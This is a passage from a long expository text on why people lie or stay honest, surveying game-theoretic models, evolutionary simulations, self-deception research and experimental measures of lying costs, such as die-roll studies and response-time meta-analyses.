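where m is a positive constant. Each person's effort helps the other if κ is positive and harms the other if it is negative. People may care about their partner's payoff as well as their own, with a weight α. Positive values of α are altruistic, and negative ones are spiteful.

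In earlier models, selection leads to α = κ/(2 − κ) if people can see each other's α. When m is 1 and κ is ½, α is one third. Two such people earn 0.469 each, compared with 0.444 for two selfish people and a maximum of 0.5. Altruists benefit because their partners expect them to make more effort, which makes it worthwhile for the partners to make more effort too.

These models assume that everybody responds to the partner's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues also allow people who always make the same effort, whoever the partner is, and so don't have to think about their partners. In a single game, if that thinking lowers a person's payoff even slightly, the only stable behaviour is the habit of making the effort that two selfish people would make. Altruists lose out because newcomers can copy their behaviour without the thinking. In the joint venture, the corresponding habit would be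 to cheat every time.

Preferences can cost less than habits when somebody plays several games that each need a different habit. Suppose each habit costs ε_P to learn and use. Having preferences costs ε_P for the single number α, plus ε_R for working out what to do. K habits then cost K·ε_P, while preferences cost ε_P + ε_R however many games there are. If ε_P is 0.001 and ε_R is 0.00001, 50 habits cost 0.05 and preferences cost 0.00101. Habits still have an advantage, because each can fit its game exactly, while one value of α has to serve in all of them.

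DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated this trade-off with populations of ten people who played two games over 30 rounds of evolution. In each round, a person usually switched to the best reply to a randomly chosen opponent, and occasionally to a random strategy.

In the first set of simulations, people spent half their time in a game where effort had almost no effect on the partner (κ = 0.001). In the other game, the effect of effort varied between simulations, from strongly harmful (κ = −0.9) to strongly helpful (κ = 0.9). With ε_P at 0.001, the population ended up with preferences instead of habits in every case but one. The exception was κ = −0.01, where the two games were so alike that a single habit did well enough in both. People became altruistic if effort was clearly helpful and spiteful if it was clearly harmful. They stayed close to selfish if κ was within 0.1 of zero.

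Another set varied how often each game came up. When people divided their time equally between a helpful game (κ = 0.5) and an equally harmful one, they became altruistic on balance. When one game had much stronger effects than the other, it shaped preferences even when it was fairly rare. A strongly harmful game that made up about a tenth of encounters produced nearly as much spite as one that made up most of them.

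A third set varied the cost of habits. When habits cost nothing, most populations settled on the selfish equilibrium. At a cost of 0.0015 per habit, all of them developed preferences about their partners. At intermediate costs, populations tended to alternate between selfish preferences and habits suited to exploiting them. Total payoffs were usually highest when costs were high. But when 90 percent of encounters were harmful, high costs led to spite and total payoffs near their lowest.

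These results show that preferences can cost less than habits, but not that they usually do. In each experiment, DiGiovanni and colleagues raised the cost of a habit until preferences almost always won, which happened when a habit cost 100 to 200 times as much as thinking. They accept that this ratio may look unrealistic, but suggest in its defence that people develop a general way of making decisions once, whereas they must learn each habit and recognise when it applies.

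They also assume that people know each other's preferences, so their model contains no pretenders. Its logic works well against a pretender who memorises what a fair person does in each situation, but less well against one who has a good general idea of fairness. Such a pretender needs only one additional number, the α he displays, and can work out what it implies in any situation. But each time he has to calculate twice, once with his own α and once with the one he displays, and decide which answer to follow. The argument for honest preferences therefore depends on how much effort the extra calculation takes and how often he gets it wrong.

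### Waiting for one large opportunity

A pretender could avoid most of the effort of pretending by rarely cheating. He would adopt the habits of honest people and watch only for an opportunity large enough to justify breaking them.

Suppose such an opportunity comes once in 100 deals, watching for it costs 0.05 per deal, and the attempt succeeds half the time. The watching costs 5, so the effective cost of deception is 5/0.5, or 10. If the opportunity is worth 30, a pretender who watches for it gains 15 on average for a cost of 5. A pretender who tried to cheat in every deal, at a cost of 1.1 each time, would pay 110 over the same 100 deals and gain only 100.

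The effort of pretending therefore deters people who would cheat often for small gains, but does little to deter someone willing to wait for a larger one. Such a person resembles the speaker who looks at what each lie would gain and is honest nine times in ten.

This does less harm than it may seem. Even if everyone were a pretender of this kind and nobody had honest preferences, only 1 percent of deals would involve an attempt to cheat. People can also guess which deals are risky. In the inspection game, the share of liars is lower when listeners have more to lose, so checking works best against the large frauds that the effort of pretending fails to prevent.

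### Newcomers who recognise each other

The newcomers who invaded a population of cheats by being honest among themselves used what game theorists call a secret handshake. The idea comes from Robson's *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1989), which considered games with several stable outcomes, some better than others. Mutants with a signal that doesn't reduce their payoff behave like the residents towards anyone who doesn't give the signal, and reach the better outcome with anyone who does.

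This works well in the joint venture with a reward of 8. Newcomers earn 2 from the cheats around them and 8 from each other. Nobody gains by faking the signal, because cheating an honest partner earns only 6. In the original venture, faking the signal is profitable, because cheating an honest partner earns 6 and honesty earns only 4. Heller and Mohlin's companion paper, *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), describes the cycle that can follow. Mutants with a costly handshake cooperate and spread, and then others copy the handshake and defect. Finally, defectors who avoid the cost of the handshake take over again. In the same paper, cooperation that relies on observing a partner's past behaviour can survive even when handshakes are available.

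Simulations in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) show a similar contrast. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, costly signals sustained some cooperation, but defection remained more common. In the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, nearly everyone came to cooperate.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that a handshake is also more complicated than a habit, so it should lower a player's payoff more. Suppose it lowers the payoff by 0.02 in the original venture. Newcomers who make up a share x of a cheating population earn 2 + 2x − 0.02, so they do better than the residents only if they make up more than 1 percent of the population. A smaller group dies out. The penalty for complexity can thus protect a dishonest population from a few honest newcomers, as well as an honest population from a few pretenders.

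Pretenders benefit from recognising each other too. Suppose level 3 costs 1.1, which makes honesty stable, and pretenders are honest among themselves. If pretenders make up a share x of the population, they earn 3.9 − x and honest people earn 4 − 2x. Honest people earn more than pretenders while pretenders are below 10 percent of the population, and less above that. An honest population could therefore resist a few pretenders but give way to a large group that arrived together.

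### Deceiving oneself first

Pretending takes effort because the pretender must keep two sets of preferences in mind, so he could escape that effort by losing sight of one of them. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes his own story shows no signs of conscious deception and avoids its mental load. Others may also punish him less if they discover the truth.

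Von Hippel and Trivers argue that people can deceive themselves because mental processes are partly separate, which lets conscious memories and attitudes differ from unconscious ones. A car dealer may have noticed a fault and still sincerely tell buyers that the car is sound.

*Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* describes an experiment that induced self-deception in some people and deliberate deception in others under the same conditions. The self-deceivers reported a lower mental load. This supports the theory, but the load was self-reported, and self-deceivers may not be the best judges of their own minds.

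In Heller and Mohlin's model, self-deception would lower the cost of deceiving, raise the chance of success, or both. If it cut the cost of level 3 from 1.1 to 0.6, the effective cost of deception would fall from 2.2 to 1.2. Pretenders would then earn 4.4 among honest people, and honesty would no longer be stable.

But a self-deceiver also has to cheat at the right moments, which is harder for someone who sincerely thinks he is fair. If he overlooks half of his opportunities to cheat, he earns 3.9, less than an honest person, and he must take more than 60 percent of them to earn more. And if he deceives himself so thoroughly that he treats people fairly even when he could safely cheat them, he has acquired the preferences he was pretending to have.

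Self-deception about facts avoids this difficulty, because the car dealer profits from his mistaken belief without having to choose when to cheat. But the belief can also hurt him, since he may buy one of the cars himself. Self-deception also makes liars harder to count, because a dealer who believes what he says is not lying under the traditional definition, even though his customers lose as much as if he were. They can still discover the fault by driving the car, however sincere he looked.

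## What lying costs people, as measured

In the models so far, deceiving someone carries a single cost, such as the cost of exaggerating for Kartik's referees. In practice this cost has two sources: the mental effort of keeping up a lie, and lying aversion, which is a reluctance to lie even when nobody could detect or punish it. A well-rehearsed liar needs little effort but may still dislike lying, and someone without scruples may still find it hard to keep a story straight. Psychologists have mostly measured the effort, in fractions of a second, and economists the reluctance, in money.

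### How much longer a lie takes

In a typical test of how much effort lying takes, a computer shows simple questions and the participant answers yes or no as fast as possible, truthfully if the question is in yellow and falsely if it is in blue. *Lying Takes Time*, by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, combined 114 studies that used this task or a similar one, with 3,307 participants. In the 90 studies with average response times, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths. The delay was 49 milliseconds when people denied recognising something, such as their own name, and 180 milliseconds when they answered the same questions both truthfully and falsely.

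This delay is very short, but it is large compared with how much it varies between people, averaging 1.26 times its standard deviation. Studies that find nothing often stay unpublished, so Suchotzki and colleagues estimated that 23 were missing, filled in their likely results, and arrived at 1.05. The figure was almost the same (1.06) in studies that recorded response times only as a side issue, whose publication depended less on finding a delay. If the delay follows a bell curve, a value of 1.05 means that about 85 percent of people are slower when they lie.

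Lying seems to take longer because the truth comes to mind first. In an experiment by Duran and colleagues, people answered by moving a Nintendo controller towards one of two options. When they lied, their arms first veered towards the true answer. None of the 114 studies analysed by Suchotzki and colleagues found that lies were significantly faster, but they had left out one study with an extreme result in that direction because its truthful answers required a button that participants rarely used.

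The delay almost vanishes in conversation. Two older reviews, which mostly covered interviews, found effects of 0.02 and 0.13. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute these small effects to stopwatch timing and the small number of questions. But interviews, like most conversations, also give liars time to prepare. In 17 further studies, participants learned how to beat the computer test, and the effect fell to 0.13, which is not clearly different from zero. This doesn't show that lying had become easier for them, since one way to beat the test is to give true answers more slowly.

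### Whether distraction makes lying harder

If lying uses up attention, distraction should hurt liars more than honest people. Aldert Vrij and colleagues proposed in 2006 that interviewers could exploit this by giving suspects a second task. In 2017 Vrij, Ronald Fisher and Hartmut Blank reported that this and related techniques, such as asking unexpected questions, made lies easier to detect. A year later, Timothy Levine, Pete Blair and Christopher Carpenter re-examined the evidence and disputed that the techniques improved detection.

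Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues (2018), in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, tested the idea using response times. They combined the results of 21 experiments on a total of 792 people, some of whom had to remember a string of letters, answer in a foreign language or go without sleep.

| | Average time for a truth | Average time for a lie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added load | 1,019 ms | 1,205 ms | 186 ms |
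| Added load | 1,054 ms | 1,201 ms | 147 ms |

The added load slowed truths and left lies almost unchanged, so the gap between them narrowed. The effect was small (−0.18, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.35 to −0.02). Only two of the 21 experiments clearly found the wider gap that Vrij's idea predicts, and eight clearly found the reverse. The average effect was −0.34 in the 11 unpublished experiments and −0.02 in the 10 published ones, perhaps because researchers or journals held back results that contradicted a popular theory.

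Verschuere and colleagues argue that people usually answer faster when they tell the truth than when they lie, but are equally slow at both when they have little attention to spare. If they are right, a tired or busy liar is at no special disadvantage. The tasks required only single answers, however, and distraction might do more harm to someone who has to keep a long story straight.

### Whether people's first impulse is to be honest

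Lies may take longer to produce even if people's first impulse is to lie. In most response-time studies, the experimenter decides when participants lie, and participants usually gain nothing by lying. Other experiments let people choose whether to lie for money and push some of them to rely on intuition, for example by hurrying them. Nils Köbis and colleagues combined 73 such results, from 12,711 people, in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (2019).

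When the lie hurt nobody in particular, relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by about 46 percent. If 30 percent of people would lie after reflection, about 39 percent would lie on impulse. When the lie hurt a specific person, relying on intuition made no clear difference, although fewer studies tested this. So people may need a moment's thought to be honest with an insurance company or a tax office, even though a lie takes slightly longer to say.

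### From a tenth of a second to years of pretence

Participants who lie on instruction skip most of what a long-term pretender has to do. One theory of deception divides lying into recalling the truth, deciding whether to lie, constructing the lie and delivering it. Participants told to lie don't have to make that decision, and when the answer is yes or no, they have almost nothing to construct. They also don't have to remember their lies for later, watch a listener's face or work out what a fair person would do. The experiments measure the effort of overriding a truth the liar already knows, which is probably a small part of the effort of pretending to have other preferences.

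Suchotzki and colleagues found that the delay was no smaller in studies that asked more questions and so gave people more practice at lying. But those studies mixed lies with truths, so people practised both. Bram Van Bockstaele and colleagues (2012) gave some of their 42 participants a training phase in which three quarters of the answers had to be lies. Lying became easier for this group, but after training it stayed easier only for the questions they had practised.

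If longer deceptions work the same way, an impostor could rehearse his life story until telling it took no effort, but an unexpected question would still take as much effort to answer as before. This supports the claim that pretending takes effort again in each new situation. But a short experiment cannot show whether years of practice would produce a more general skill.

### A die that nobody else sees

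To measure people's reluctance to lie, researchers need lies that nobody can detect, but this makes the liars hard to count. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi solved this problem in 2013 by having each participant roll a die in private and report the number. Participants received that many Swiss francs, except that a six paid nothing. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but if far more than a sixth of a large group reports a five, some of them must have lied.

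Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies that used this design or a similar one with coins or urns. On average, the 44,390 participants took only 23 percent of the extra money they could have gained by lying. If a die pays 1 to 6, an honest group averages 3.5 and a group that lies as much as possible averages 6, so taking 23 percent of the difference gives an average of about 4.1. With a coin, the same percentage means that 62 percent report the winning side, so about 23 percent of those who toss the losing side are lying, assuming that no winners claim to have lost.

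The most that a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and the amount made almost no difference to how much people lied. People who reported many times lied less. In most of the studies the experimenter paid, but people behaved much the same in almost a dozen where the money came from another participant. Journals have retracted several well-known papers on dishonesty since 2021 over concerns about fabricated data, but a pattern this consistent across 90 studies is unlikely to depend on any one laboratory.

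Some of the liars also didn't claim the highest payoff they could have. In almost every study with a six-sided die, more than a sixth of people reported the second-best number, and a sixth is the share expected if everyone reported honestly.

### Which explanations fail

People may be reluctant to lie because lying makes them feel bad, because they want to seem honest, or because they go along with what they think others do. Abeler and colleagues found eleven models that could reproduce the patterns in the 90 studies. A model in which people care *only* about seeming to have told the truth was not among them, because in that model people would often all give the same report, which never happens. To choose among the eleven, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with 1,610 students.

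They began by varying how believable a lie was. Students drew a chip in private and received the amount they reported, either £4 or £10. In one group 10 percent of the chips were worth £10, and in the other 60 percent were. The groups differed in size so that about 131 people in each would draw £4. In the first group 80 people reported £4, and in the second 43 did, so about 39 percent of those with a low chip lied in the first and 67 percent in the second. A false claim of £10 attracts less suspicion when many people can truthfully make it. About 78 percent of the £10 claims were false in the first group, compared with 31 percent in the second. If feeling bad about lying were the only thing that deterred people, the share of others with a high chip would make no difference.

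Another experiment changed students' beliefs about how many others had claimed £10. One group imagined an earlier experiment in which few people had claimed it, and a second group imagined one in which many had. Both then guessed how many really had, and their average guesses were 41 and 62 percent. If people copy each other, the second group should have lied more, but 49 percent of its members claimed £10, compared with 55 percent of the first group, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a weak tendency to copy others, but a realistic version of the copying model predicted a much larger effect.

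A third experiment let the experimenter detect lies without learning who told them. Students chose their own desks, each with an envelope of ten £1 coins and a computer that drew a number from 1 to 10. They took as many coins as the number they claimed to have drawn and left without meeting anyone. The experimenter later counted the remaining coins and compared them with the computer's record. These students took considerably less than others who drew chips in private. Nobody took fewer coins than they had drawn, and about 60 percent of the liars took all ten.

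| Explanation | More honest winners | Belief that more people claim to win | Experimenter can see the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying feels bad | No change | No change | No change |
| Lying feels bad, but less so if others lie | Less lying | More lying | No change |
| Dislike of earning more or less than others | No change | More lying | No change |
| Lying feels bad, and people want to seem honest | More lying | Could go either way | Behaviour changes |
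| **What happened** | **More lying** | **No clear change** | **Less lying** |

Only two of the models survived, and both combine a dislike of lying with a wish to seem honest. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2012), in *Why do people tell the truth?*, also found evidence of a dislike of lying. In their experiment, none of the other motives they considered would lead anyone to tell the truth, yet more than a third of the participants did.

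Uri Gneezy, Agne Kajackaite and Joel Sobel reached a similar conclusion in 2018 by studying the size of lies. A lie can be large because the claim is far from the truth, brings in a lot of money, or is unlikely to be true. Most liars claimed the maximum, but more told partial lies, claiming less than the maximum, when the experimenter could not see the true outcome. This makes sense if people want to seem honest, because a smaller claim looks less suspicious when the truth is hidden. If the experimenter can see the truth, any lie is obvious, so a liar may as well claim the maximum. Partial lies were also more common when the best outcome was rarer and claiming it was therefore harder to believe.

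### Being believed and being thought honest

In the two surviving models, seeming honest means either having a particular report believed or being thought to have an honest character. *Signaling motives in lying games* (Fries, 2024) illustrates the difference with a professor whose students write on the day of an exam to say they are sick. Some are lying, either because of a family emergency or to avoid the work. If the professor learns that emergencies are common, she will think better of the students who lie, because fewer of them are shirking, but she will have no more reason to believe that any particular student is sick.

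The difference matters when more people who never lie join a population. Reports become more credible, so people who only want to be believed will lie more, as strategic types do in the inspection game. But people who care about their character will lie less, because liars now compare worse with everyone else. Whether honest people make others more honest may therefore depend on which motive is stronger.

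Abeler and colleagues' tests cannot separate the two, but other experiments suggest that character matters. Bašić and Quercia (2022) found that observers were less willing to employ or lend money to people who had reported high numbers. Le Maux and colleagues (2021) found that information about other people's lies affected behaviour even when the experimenter could see every lie, so nobody had credibility to protect. Fries suggests that character matters more among people who will deal with each other again, and that someone filling in a tax return may mainly want to avoid suspicion.

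### A few people tell most lies

People differ widely in how often they lie. In 2010 Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Franklin Boster reported a survey in which 1,000 American adults said how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 60 percent of respondents reported none, and about 5 percent told almost half of the lies.

People asked about a single day might have had an unusually bad one, so Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan followed 632 people for 91 days. They reported in 2021 that about three quarters of them consistently told few lies. Stable differences between people accounted for about 58 percent of the variation in how often they lied, and day-to-day changes accounted for the rest.

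These figures rely on people reporting their own lies, and frequent liars may report theirs inaccurately. Almost 90 percent of the lies in the longer study were white lies, so harmful lies could be distributed differently. But if 5 percent of people do tell half of all lies, a randomly chosen lie has an even chance of coming from one of them. Discovering that someone has lied once then raises the probability that they are a prolific liar from 5 to about 50 percent, provided that prolific liars are no better than others at hiding their lies. Listeners therefore have a good reason to remember who has lied to them.

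### How the costs compare with the gains

The effort measured in experiments is far too small to keep anyone honest. At 20 dollars an hour, a delay of 115 milliseconds costs less than a tenth of a cent. In Heller and Mohlin's version of the joint venture, honesty is stable only if the effective cost of deception is at least 2, which is half of what an honest partner earns. If effort does deter pretenders, the deterrent must come from planning, remembering and the risk of slips, which no one has measured in a comparable way.

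Abeler and colleagues fitted a simple model to a game in which people roll a die and are paid the number they report, from 1 to 6. In the model, each lie costs the liar 3, plus the probability that the report is false multiplied by how much that person cares about seeming honest, which ranges from 0 to 12. In equilibrium, 37 percent of those who report a six are lying. Someone who rolls a one could therefore gain 5 by claiming a six, but with average concern about seeming honest, the lie would cost them 3 + 0.37 × 6, or about 5.2. About 13 percent of all reports in the model are false, and the predicted reports are close to those in the 90 studies.

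The fixed cost of lying alone is 60 percent of the largest possible gain. People behave much the same whatever the stakes, so this cost has to grow with the amount of money, from roughly 60 cents when a lie can gain a dollar to 30 dollars when it can gain 50. These figures are rough because Abeler and colleagues built their model to show that such an explanation can work, not to measure each cost exactly. The experiments also provide little evidence about frauds worth thousands of dollars.

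Even a strong reluctance to lie may do little to reduce lying where people check. In the inspection game, suppose that this reluctance takes 6, or 60 percent, off every liar's gain of 10. Listeners then need to check only 10 percent of statements, instead of 25 percent, to keep lying unprofitable. The share of liars stays at 5 percent, as it does when the penalty is heavier. Listeners could stop checking altogether only if fewer than 5 percent of speakers would lie to someone who never checked. By comparison, about 12 percent of all reports are false in the coin version of the experiments.

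### Two types or a continuum

If everyone were either committed to honesty or strategic and indifferent to it, higher stakes would make no difference as long as the gain was positive. The 90 studies roughly fit that prediction, but the experiment with the chips does not fit the two types. When false claims became more believable, the rate of lying rose by 28 percentage points, so more than a quarter of people probably lie in one situation but not in the other, and belong to neither type.

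The effect of stakes may also depend on whether people fear suspicion. In a 2017 experiment, Kajackaite and Gneezy asked some people to guess a die roll in their heads and then say whether they had been right, so nobody could expose a lie. These people lied more when the stakes were higher. When lies can be exposed, a wish to seem honest might grow with the stakes and hide this effect. In a 2023 version of his paper, Fries also cites Gibson, Tanner and Wagner, who found that many people start to lie once the gain is large enough.

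Finding a few prolific liars doesn't prove that there are two types of people either. Suppose that everyone has ten chances a day to lie, and that most of the gains are small, so that the chance of a gain larger than *x* is e^(−x). A person who lies only when the gain is larger than *x* then tells an average of 10e^(−x) lies a day. If this threshold is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across people, with no separate groups, about 71 percent of people tell no lies on a given day, and the 5 percent with the lowest thresholds tell 39 percent of all lies. The corresponding figures in the survey were 60 percent and almost half.

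A continuum of lying costs therefore fits the evidence better than two types of people, although some people may never lie for any amount of money. The "committed" share in a model then depends on the situation as well as the population. With £6 to gain, about 61 percent of the students who drew a low chip were honest when a lie would have looked suspicious, but only 33 percent were honest when a lie would have been easy to believe.

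## When lying limits itself and when it spreads

In the inspection game, lying stops spreading because listeners check more when there are more liars. But real listeners may be unable to check more, liars may have less to fear from exposure once lying is common, or people may give up on honesty because they expect others to lie. In each case, more lying can make lying more attractive, and a mostly honest population can become mostly dishonest.

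### Checks that keep up and checks that don't

In the original lying example, a speaker gains from lying only if the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. Listeners keep the share of lies at 5 percent because they check everything when the share is higher and nothing when it is lower. Another version of the example replaces the listeners with an office that can investigate only 10 of every 100 statements. In this version, lies leave clues, so the office investigates only lies and exposes every one it investigates.

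| Statements that are lies | Liar's average payoff if listeners check as needed | Liar's average payoff with the office |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | −30 |
| 5% | 0 | −30 |
| 20% | −30 | −10 |
| 40% | −30 | 0 |
| 60% | −30 | 3.3 |
| 80% | −30 | 5 |

With the office, the tipping point is 40 percent of people lying. If fewer lie, the office can expose enough of the lies to deter people, and lying dies out. If more lie, the office has too many lies to check, and everybody ends up lying.

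The office can keep everyone honest because it stays open even when it has nothing to investigate. If the government closed it because it found no lies, lying would return, as it does when listeners stop checking. Penalties also matter more than in the inspection game, since doubling the penalty to 60 raises the tipping point from 40 to 70 percent. A temporary increase in investigations can also have a lasting effect. When 80 percent of statements are lies, the office needs more than 20 investigations per 100 statements to make lying unprofitable, but once the share falls below 40 percent, 10 are enough again.

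All this depends on the office having clues about which statements are lies. If lies look just like true statements, the office has to choose at random what to check, and it exposes 10 percent of lies however many there are. A liar then gains 6 on average, and nothing stops lying from spreading.

### When exposure costs less

Exposure hurts a liar most where people trust those who have not been caught. Suppose future trust is worth 49h to a speaker, where h is the share of people who are honest. Its value falls as h falls because people who expect lies offer everyone fewer deals. If a lie gains 5 and one lie in five is detected, the average loss from lying is 9.8h. Lying therefore pays if fewer than about 51 percent of people are honest, so this share is another tipping point.

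But distrust also makes lies less likely to succeed. If the gain falls to 5h, it is about half the average loss at every level of honesty, and the tipping point disappears. Weaker stigma should therefore matter most for lies whose gain doesn't depend on anyone's trust, such as a false tax return that the authorities accept unless they audit it.

### Honesty that depends on other people's honesty

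In *What Affects the Level of Honesty in an Economy* (1985), Raaj Kumar Sah, an economist then at Yale, built an early model in which people learn from experience whether honesty is worthwhile. Sah assumed that it is better to be honest with an honest partner and dishonest with a dishonest one, as in the joint venture with a reward of 8. Gauthier's condition is similar in that it is easier to meet when more people are constrained maximisers.

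People in the model don't know how many others are honest. Each starts with a belief that is equivalent to having already met u honest people and w dishonest ones. After k meetings, s of them with honest people, the estimate of the honest share is

(u + s)/(u + w + k).

Suppose honesty earns a person H more than dishonesty when their partner is honest, and D less when their partner is dishonest. The person is honest if they estimate the chance of an honest partner to be at least D/(H + D), which is one half in the joint venture with a reward of 8. Each honest person raises other people's estimates and so encourages them to be honest, and dishonest people have the opposite effect.

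In Sah's simplest example, people live for a fixed number of periods and meet one random person in each. Everyone starts out honest but turns dishonest for good after meeting one dishonest person. If people live for four periods or more, a few dishonest people are enough to make dishonesty spread through an honest population. With four periods, people have had an average of 1.5 past meetings, so each dishonest person is replaced by about 1.5 others while dishonesty is rare. Dishonesty spreads until only 41 percent of people are honest, or 28 percent if they live for five periods. With two periods, the average is half a meeting, and dishonesty dies out.

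Honesty can also spread. If everyone lives for four periods, starts out dishonest, and turns honest for good after one honest partner, 59 percent are honest in the long run.

Sah notes that a population can have several stable levels of honesty with unstable ones between them, but gives no worked example. Suppose people live for ten periods and half are honest in their first period. After that, they do whatever most of their past partners did, or what they did in their first period if there is a tie. The population settles at about 93 percent honest if more than half of it is honest at the start, and at about 7 percent if less than half is. Most of the dishonest people in the honest population are newcomers who have not met anyone yet.

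Two populations with identical people and payoffs can therefore have very different levels of honesty. Beliefs also matter more than in the inspection game. Sah proved that greater initial optimism about others never lowers the actual level of honesty and can raise it. People may be too pessimistic, since they overestimate how much others lie, according to PsyPost's *new psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*.

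Experiments give mixed results on whether people become dishonest when they expect others to be. Abeler and colleagues changed students' beliefs about how many others had claimed the higher payment and found no clear effect on lying. But *Norm, gender, and bribe-giving* reports that players in a bribery game conformed to how much others bribed. The two results may be compatible, because a student who reports truthfully loses nothing when others lie, while someone who refuses to bribe can lose to those who do. Sah's argument depends on honesty becoming less worthwhile as others turn dishonest, which is more likely in the bribery game.

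People committed to following rules may slow the spread of lying. In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, Gross and De Dreu (2020) first measured how far people would follow arbitrary rules at their own expense. They then found that pairs and groups with at least one strong rule-follower coordinated on cheating less often.

### When listeners can only disbelieve

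Listeners who cannot check a claim may still refuse to believe it. Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019) studied this in *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*, using a version of Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy's sender-receiver game. The sender rolls a die in private and tells the receiver a number, which may be false. The receiver then guesses the roll. Both get 0 if the guess is right; otherwise the sender gets s and the receiver gets r. A receiver who believes the message guesses the reported number, and one who doesn't picks one of the other five at random.

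The signs of s and r define four kinds of lie. The table also gives simulation results for a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

| Kind of lie | Sender | Receiver | Result of the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | gains | loses | Most people lie and most disbelieve |
| Altruistic white | loses | gains | Most people lie and most disbelieve |
| Pareto white | gains | gains | Any level of lying, depending on the payoffs |
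| Spiteful | loses | loses | Everyone tells the truth and believes |

This account is mainly about black lies. Let t be the share of messages that are true. Receivers who believe a message are right with probability t. Those who disbelieve it are right with probability (1 − t)/5, because after a lie the true number is one of the remaining five. These probabilities are equal when t is one sixth. A similar calculation shows that senders are indifferent between lying and telling the truth when receivers believe one sixth of messages. In the only equilibrium, therefore, one sixth of senders tell the truth and five sixths lie.

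One sixth is also the chance of guessing a die roll without any message. Receivers learn nothing in this equilibrium, as in Sobel's babbling equilibrium. Disbelief limits lying here only once messages have become worthless. Checking can hold the share of liars at 5 percent because a check, unlike disbelief, reveals something about the individual statement.

Capraro and colleagues simulated populations of 500 to 1,000 people who played both sender and receiver and tended to copy those who earned more. The results depended on the payoffs and did not match the equilibrium. When the receiver's loss was 0.5, about 90 percent or more usually ended up lying and believing nobody. But when the sender's gain was only about 0.01, almost everyone lied and still believed others.

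In the simulations of black lies, some people told the truth but did not believe others. They were not necessarily honest in the ordinary sense, since a sender who expects not to be believed can mislead a receiver by telling the truth. People who both told the truth and believed others survived only when lies were spiteful.

### Honest neighbours

People mostly deal with the same few others, and this can help honesty. *Lying on networks* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2020) compared a well-mixed population with networks of 500 people arranged in a ring, each linked to the four nearest, in some versions with a few random links across the ring. When a black lie raised the sender's payoff by 0.2 and lowered the receiver's by 1, people who told the truth and believed others disappeared from the well-mixed population but made up about 10 percent of the networks, and almost 20 percent of one of them.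 Liars who believed nobody made up 80 percent of the well-mixed population and about 50 percent of the networks.

Networks favoured honesty about black lies only when the sender gained less than the receiver lost. This may be because people on a network mostly meet neighbours, who have often copied the same behaviour. Two truthful people who believe each other earn 0. Two liars who believe each other earn an average of (s + r)/2 each, which is −0.4 in this example, and two liars who don't believe each other earn −0.32 each. A cluster of honest people therefore does better than a cluster of liars whenever lies do more harm than good, although a single liar among honest people does better still.

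These percentages are shares of runs, not of a mixed population. Capraro and colleagues report that every run ended with everybody behaving the same way, so 10 percent means that one run in ten ended with everyone honest. The final states are not necessarily stable. Where everyone lies and disbelieves, a newcomer who told the truth would mislead every receiver instead of four in five, and so earn more. The simulations include no such newcomers, a limitation they share with Ishikawa and Fontanari's small populations.

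A lie can also reach several people at once, and how each responds can affect the others. If a false rumour sends shoppers to a shop that has no supplies when another does, those who disbelieve it benefit when others are fooled, while those who believe it face a crowd as well as empty shelves. *Evolution of honesty in higher-order social networks* (Kumar, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2021) added such effects to the game. For one set of payoffs, truthful believers almost vanished from a well-mixed population but reached nearly 70 percent when people interacted in overlapping groups of four. Their share fell as groups grew, to nearly zero in groups of ten or more.

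Kumar and colleagues then ran the model on records of real face-to-face contacts. With the same payoffs, truthful believers reached about 17 percent in a primary school, 30 percent in a high school, 32 percent in an office and more than 60 percent at a conference. The behavior was still simulated, however, and the people in the model could not check statements or remember who had lied to them.

### Honesty in 23 countries

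If dishonesty spreads, people who grow up around it should be less honest even when nobody can catch them. *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (Gächter and Schulz, 2016) tests this with 2,568 students in 23 countries. It combines measures of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud from 2003 into an index of rule violations for each country. At least eight years later, the students played Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's die game, with payments adjusted to local prices. They rolled twice but had to report the first roll, and a 6 paid nothing.

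Honest students would claim 2.5 units on average, and students who lied as much as possible would claim 5. Students who reported the better of their two rolls would average 3.47, and some psychologists think people find this kind of lie easier to justify. The average claim was 3.17 in the 14 countries with fewer violations than the world average, and 3.53 in the other nine. In the first group of countries, students therefore took 27 percent of the extra money they could have gained by lying, and in the second they took 41 percent.

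The share who lied as much as possible averaged 16 percent and was unrelated to the index. The estimated share of fully honest students was lower where violations were common, so the difference between countries seems to come from people who lie a little. The estimates of the fully honest share ranged from 4 to 87 percent, but they are rough. Each is six times the share who reported a 6, and with about 112 students per country, chance alone could easily move it by 15 percentage points.

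After allowing for their own norms and backgrounds, students claimed 0.115 units more for each additional point on the index. That amounts to a difference of about 0.6 units between Austria, at −3.1, and Georgia, at 2.0. The full statistical model accounts for only 2.2 percent of the variation in individual claims, but much of that variation comes from the luck of the die, so the low percentage doesn't mean that the surroundings hardly matter.

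The students were too young to have caused the rule violations of 2003, but their parents' attitudes may have affected both those violations and the students' dishonesty, as may wealth, institutions and culture. Gächter and Schulz's statistical analysis of the causes of rule violations suggests that weak institutions and less individualist cultures contribute to them, but it does not establish that the violations make individuals less honest.

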